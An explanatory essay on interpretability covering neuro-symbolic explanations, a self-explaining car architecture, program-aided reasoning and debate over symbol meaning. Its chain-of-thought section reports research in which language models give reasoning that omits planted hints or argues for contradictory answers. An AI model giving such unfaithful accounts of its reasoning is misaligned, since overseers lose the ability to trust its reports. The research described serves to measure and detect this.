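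## Systems that pair a neural reader with a symbolic program

Language models give unreliable reports about their own activations. MYCIN reported its steps exactly, but only because a doctor typed in the facts it reasoned about. In a neuro-symbolic system, a neural network turns raw input, such as a picture or a question in English, into named items, and a symbolic program works out the answer from them. The program can give an exact trace from the named items to the answer, but the trace doesn't show how the network produced those items or whether they are right.

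### Explaining a Pacman puzzle backwards

Paul and colleagues tested such a system on a puzzle based on the video game Pacman. The input is a picture of a 25-cell board with an actor (the player's figure), a flag and eight ghosts. A network classifies each cell separately as "actor", "flag", "ghost" or "empty". A logic program then computes the length of the shortest path from the actor to the flag that avoids the ghosts.

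Their method, called hierarchical explanation, works backward from the program's answer. It finds a set of cell labels that guarantees the answer, then a set of pixels in each of those cells that guarantees its label. It ignores the other cells. Both kinds of set are sufficient reasons, like the ones for the lending rule.

A smaller board shows how this works:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
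| Top | actor | ghost | flag |
| Centre | empty | empty | empty |
| Bottom | empty | ghost | empty |

The ghost in the top row blocks the direct route, so the actor has to go through the centre row, which takes four steps instead of two. To explain why the path isn't shorter, we keep the positions of the actor and the flag and remove the ghosts one at a time. The path still takes four steps without the bottom ghost but only two without the top one, so the explanation needs to include only the top ghost. It can also omit the empty cells, because putting a ghost in one of them could not shorten the path.

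Three labels therefore guarantee a path of at least four steps on any board with one actor and one flag. Guaranteeing exactly four steps would also require the labels of the three empty cells on the detour. Paul and colleagues likewise explain why the path in their example has a length of at least 5.

The next step is to explain the label "ghost" in the top row. Each cell in the real puzzle has 400 pixels. A verifier, a program that proves facts about networks, tests the pixels one at a time. It releases a pixel if the label would stay the same whatever colours that pixel and those already released took. Otherwise, it keeps the pixel fixed. The pixels still fixed at the end guarantee the label.

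### Why the network takes longer to explain

Paul and colleagues compared this method with SHAP, a popular technique that estimates how much each input contributed to a result but guarantees nothing. These are the averages for the Pacman puzzle, whose pictures have 10,000 pixels:

| What they explained | How they explained the pixels | Pixels in the explanation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program, then network | Verifier, for all possible pictures | 1,617 | 8 min 13 s |
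| Program, then network | Verifier, for similar pictures only | 1,033 | 10 min 4 s |
| Program, then network | SHAP | 1,728 | 1 s |
| Both together, as a black box | SHAP | 456 | 20 h 45 min |
| A purely neural system | SHAP | 7,038 | 5 min 14 s |

The first and third rows differ only in how they explain the pixels, so explaining the program can't take more than about a second. Nearly all of the eight minutes goes into proving facts about the network. The program works with 25 labels, and removing a ghost takes one quick recalculation. The network has 128 hidden units and receives 1,200 colour values for each cell. Each time the verifier tests a pixel, it must rule out every harmful combination of those values. Restricting the guarantee to similar pictures saved time on four of the study's six tasks, but not on this one.

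The part of the explanation about labels is also more informative. On average, the program's answer depended on 4.4 of the 25 cells. Those cells contain about 1,780 pixels, and the full guarantee needed about 91% of those pixels. A reader learns which ghosts mattered, but almost nothing about which features of a picture make it a ghost.

The choice of pixels is also partly arbitrary, because it depends on the order in which the verifier tests them. If it starts at the top left, it releases most of the pixels there, and the explanation ends up near the bottom of the picture. Paul and colleagues tested dark pixels and pixels near the edges first, so that the remaining pixels would show the bright figure in the middle. The guarantee is valid for any order, but this one produces a more natural-looking picture.

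Splitting the task did not reduce accuracy. The split system was right on all the test boards, while a much larger purely neural system was right on 89% and was too big for the verifier. Treating the program and network together as a black box gave the smallest explanation in the table, but its 456 pixels were scattered over all the cells, and Paul and colleagues say it makes no sense.

The guarantees hold whether or not the labels are correct. Suppose the top middle cell of the small board is empty, but the network mistakes a smudge there for a ghost. The program then returns four steps instead of the correct two. The explanation cites a ghost in that cell, and the verifier can prove that the pixels guarantee the label "ghost". This is an exact account of how the system reached a wrong answer, and it is still useful because anyone who compares the cited cell with the picture can see that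 there is no ghost.

### A car whose parts explain themselves to one another

Data from another sensor can sometimes reveal a wrong label without a person's help. In her doctoral thesis, *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations* (2020), Leilani Gilpin designed an architecture for self-driving cars based on this idea. Each subsystem has a monitor that translates its output into a shared symbolic language, checks it against common-sense rules and produces an explanation of the result. A program called the synthesiser then compares these explanations and selects which to rely on.

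Gilpin's main example is an accident in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was crossing a road in Arizona with a bicycle. The car's sensors had registered her about six seconds before the impact, but its software classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. In a simulation of the accident, the monitors gave these accounts:

| Subsystem | Description | Verdict | Recommendation |
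|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | A vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object in the same place | Unreasonable | Discount this account |
| LiDAR (a laser distance sensor) | A large moving object | Reasonable | Avoid it |
| Tactics (brakes, steering and power) | Moving fast and straight ahead for 10 seconds | Reasonable | Proceed |

The synthesiser has a rule that anything large, moving and close is a threat, and a goal that the car should avoid threats. The object LiDAR detected met all three conditions, so the synthesiser followed LiDAR, discounted the vision system and advised the car to veer and slow down. Using the tactics account, it explained that the car should not simply stop because it was travelling too fast.

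Each of these conclusions follows from recorded facts and rules, so the combined account is exact from the descriptions onward. The simulation doesn't show that the architecture would have prevented the accident. Gilpin took the vision system's labels from the accident report and adjusted the LiDAR data by hand because the simulator could not show a person walking with a bicycle.

The vision network's monitor also reports only that the labels are inconsistent, not why the network produced them. The synthesiser can't justify its priorities, just as MYCIN couldn't justify its rules. Gilpin ranked passenger safety first, then the passenger's feeling of safety, then comfort and efficiency. People outside the car aren't on the list, so the synthesiser treats the pedestrian only as a threat to the passenger.

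Gilpin also tested the architecture on recorded driving data, after changing the label or size of half the objects in each frame. When the system reported everything the monitors flagged, it was correct on 85.6% of the objects. Adding the synthesiser and its safety rules raised this to 93.5% and reduced missed errors from 7.3% to 1.7% of all objects.

One of its correct detections shows how an exact account can still lead to a bad decision. Gilpin had relabelled a pedestrian as a traffic cone, and the system correctly rejected the label because the object was too tall for a cone. But it had no better label to replace it with, and it reported that it was ignoring objects detected to the right, where the pedestrian was.

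Gilpin's *Accountability Layers* (2023) asks whether self-explaining architectures could help anticipate failures instead of justifying them afterwards. Few such systems exist. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde, 2026) reviewed 105 papers and found that most approaches were still only concepts and that there was no standard way to evaluate them.

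### Reasoning written in words

In chain of thought, a language model writes out its reasoning in ordinary language before it answers. The model composes this text instead of recording its own operations, though the result looks like a trace. The model reads the text when it writes the answer, so the text can affect the answer, but the model can also use the question directly or rely on something it never wrote down.

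A chain of thought can be unfaithful by including reasoning that the model didn't use or by leaving out something that affected the answer. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) lists both in one of its prompts.

Researchers test whether a model uses its written reasoning by editing that reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) inserted mistakes into chains of thought or paraphrased them in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. The models relied heavily on the written reasoning in some tasks and mostly ignored it in others. Larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks.

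To test explanations for omissions, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model answers B without the hint and C with it, the hint affected the answer, and a faithful explanation should mention it. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (Huang and Deng, 2026) summarises the results of such experiments. In early work, prompts biased towards a wrong answer reduced accuracy by a third, and the models justified their wrong answers without mentioning the bias. In later experiments, reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought, stated the true cause of their answer only 25% of the time for some types of hint.

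The percentages depend on how researchers decide whether a chain of thought acknowledges the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study of how much the choice of classifier matters. Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints, which are artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to opposite questions. For example, a model might answer yes both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked whether it is shorter, with a plausible argument each time. Reasoning models did better on this test but were still not fully faithful.

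A newer approach compares the text with the model's activations. In *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026), models worked on mathematical problems, some of which had no solution. The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier, to tell from the activations whether a problem was solvable, and had another model judge whether the written reasoning treated it as solvable. The text and the activations conflict if the probe indicates that a problem is unsolvable but the model keeps trying to solve it in writing. Such a conflict doesn't prove that the text is unfaithful. The probe was trained on whether each problem was actually solvable, so it might detect information that the model has but never uses.

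### Reasoning that runs as a program

Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had ordinary software carry out the reasoning instead. A language model translates the question into a program, and an interpreter or another solver runs it to produce the answer. Suppose the question is what a coat originally cost if it costs £80 after a 20% discount. The model might write:

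```
price_now = 80
discount = 0.20
original = price_now / (1 - discount)
```

The interpreter returns 100. This answer depends only on these lines, so the program exactly explains the steps that produced it. Changing 80 to 40 changes the answer to 50, while changing a number in an ordinary chain of thought might not affect the answer.

But the model might write `price_now * (1 + discount)` in the last line, which gives 96. This is wrong because taking 20% off £96 leaves £76.80. The trace of the wrong program is just as exact as that of the right one, and neither shows why the model chose its formula. The University of Pennsylvania's project page, *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, names the interpretability of this translation step as the remaining challenge.

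The method's exactness didn't make it less accurate. Lyu and colleagues report that it did better than ordinary chain of thought on 9 of 10 benchmarks, with relative accuracy gains ranging from 3.4% on planning to 21.4% on questions about relations.

*Logic-LM* (2023), which uses a similar method for logic problems, claims that its reasoning is guaranteed to be faithful as long as the model formulates the problem correctly. This seems to confuse faithfulness with correctness. The solver's steps are a faithful account of the answer even when the formulation is wrong, because they produce that answer. The formulation needs to be correct for the answer to be right.

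*Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) gives an example of a formulation that fails. The problem states that a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and that Harry read *Walden*. Anyone can see that Harry gained knowledge. But a literal translation contains only these two statements:

- If x is a person, y is a book and x reads y, then x gains knowledge.
- Harry reads *Walden*.

The solver returns "uncertain", which is correct given its input, because that input includes no statement that Harry is a person or that *Walden* is a book.

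Such failures seem to be common in difficult translations. Huang and Deng cite a study in which a strong model translated only 38 of 150 mathematical statements perfectly, and another in which rewording a statement without changing its meaning affected whether the translation was valid. They also point out that many systems use a language model to report the solver's result to the user. A solver can supply a certificate that lets another program check its result, but the certificate doesn't cover the sentence the user reads. This is easy to fix for yes-or-no questions, because ordinary code can print the conclusion.

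Even when the program is correct, the solver may not have done all the reasoning. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (2026) describes how a model can work out part of the answer in its chain of thought and then write it into the program. In the paper's example, Ann, Bob and Cy sit in chairs 1 to 3, with Ann to the left of Bob and Cy not in chair 1. Bob can't be in chair 1 because Ann is to his left, so Ann must be. If the model deduces this in its chain of thought and writes `ann = 1`, the program's trace will list Ann's chair as a given. The trace is exact, but it leaves out that deduction, and nobody can be sure that the steps written in the chain of thought are the ones the model actually used.

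### What the symbols refer to

All these traces rely on names such as "ghost", "large object" and "discount". The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022) that logical and probabilistic models look interpretable mainly because people trust the names on their variables. His example is a diagram in which the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of which can make the pavement wet and therefore slippery.

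The computer does not use these words, so someone could replace them with random strings, or with words about sleep and exercise, and the calculations would be the same. For Wentworth, interpretability means connecting the parts of a model to things in the world. On this view, working out what an unnamed variable stands for is much the same problem as working out what a unit in a neural network responds to.

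The lending tree illustrates his point. If we rename income, collateral and credit history to q7, q2 and q9, the trace for one applicant becomes "q7 good, q2 bad, q9 good, approve". The trace is still exact, and we can still prove that q7 and q9 were enough for approval, but an applicant who reads it learns almost nothing. An exact trace doesn't depend on what the names refer to, so it provides no evidence about what they mean.

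In neuro-symbolic systems, a label can be wrong even when every answer is right. In one task, Paul and colleagues had a system decide which of two handwritten binary numbers is greater. They trained the network that reads the digits only through the whole system's answers, and never told it which digit a picture showed. For this task, that was enough to determine what the labels meant, because a network that consistently swapped 0 and 1 would get the comparisons backwards.

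Other tasks don't determine what the network's labels mean. Suppose the program only had to decide whether two digits were the same. If the network read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0, the program would still give the right answer every time, but its explanations would name the wrong digits. The Pacman puzzle has a similar symmetry, since the path from the actor to the flag is as long as the path back. A network trained only on path lengths could swap the labels "actor" and "flag" and still get the right length on every board.

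Several people who replied to Wentworth thought he had gone too far. One objection is that interpretability depends on size. If a probabilistic model needs 5 unnamed quantities for a task and a neural network needs 5,000, the probabilistic model is easier to interpret. If they need a trillion and a quadrillion, neither is readable, and the difference hardly matters. Another objection is that a reader can understand how a model's parts combine without knowing what they refer to. A decision tree with meaningless names still shows which tests led to a decision, which is harder to see in a network.

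Designers can also give a name its meaning when they build a system, for example by having the program set a variable called "season" by looking up the date in a calendar. Wentworth replied that variables in large programs written by people often stop matching what their names suggest, and that many ordinary bugs are of this kind.

Another exchange concerned a program that detects trees by looking for green pixels. A critic called it interpretable because anyone who reads the code can predict that it will fail in an autumn forest. Wentworth would not, because the variable named "tree" doesn't reliably track trees. They disagree largely about whether "interpretable" means that people can follow a program's steps and predict where it will fail, or that its variable names accurately describe what they track.

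Wentworth is right about names, but the title of his post is stronger than his argument supports. Exact steps are useful even when a name is wrong, because they let someone find the mistake. In the Pacman puzzle, a person only has to check four or five labels against the picture.

### Understandable parts or readable matrices

One response to these difficulties is to build an intelligent program entirely from parts that people understand. Supporters point to QuickSort, a standard method for sorting lists. It picks one item, divides the rest into smaller and larger ones, and repeats this on each group. A person reading the code can see that the sorted list will contain exactly the same items as the original.

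Even QuickSort is harder to understand than it looks. If it always picks the first item as the pivot, it needs about 11,000 comparisons on average to sort 1,000 items in random order, but 499,500 if the items are already sorted. The code determines both numbers, but a reader has to do some mathematics to find them.

A more serious objection is that an intelligent system has to know an enormous number of facts, such as that tyres are usually black. Either people type them in, as they did for Cyc, or the system learns them from data. A system that learns will find millions of regularities that nobody has named, which brings back Wentworth's problem. Understandable parts can guarantee an exact trace of how the system uses its knowledge, but not that people can understand the knowledge itself.

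*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, argues the opposite, that the large tables of numbers in neural networks may be as readable as any alternative. All the generally intelligent systems we know of, including brains, consist of huge numbers of simple connected units. Artificial networks are the easiest of these to study, because researchers can copy them and read every weight, and the units compute in a fixed order. On this view, language models are hard to understand because they model everything people write about, and any other system that predicted text as well would be just as hard.

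Some of the evidence from small networks supports this. Researchers found three-line programs in trained transformers when the task had a short solution. But nobody has built a symbolic system that predicts text as well as a large language model, so the central claim remains untested. Reading every weight also provides only a trace of the arithmetic, which was already available.

A middle way is to push networks towards simpler structures during training, as OpenAI did with its weight-sparse transformer. A contributor to the discussion *Insofar as you've missed reality's ontology* doubts that this will be easy, because too little pressure leaves the network as messy as before and too much makes it perform badly. They estimate that a useful degree of sparsity makes training 100 to 1,000 times less efficient. For now, neuro-symbolic systems work best where people already know the rule, as they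 do for shortest paths, and need a network only for things they can't easily define, such as what a ghost looks like.
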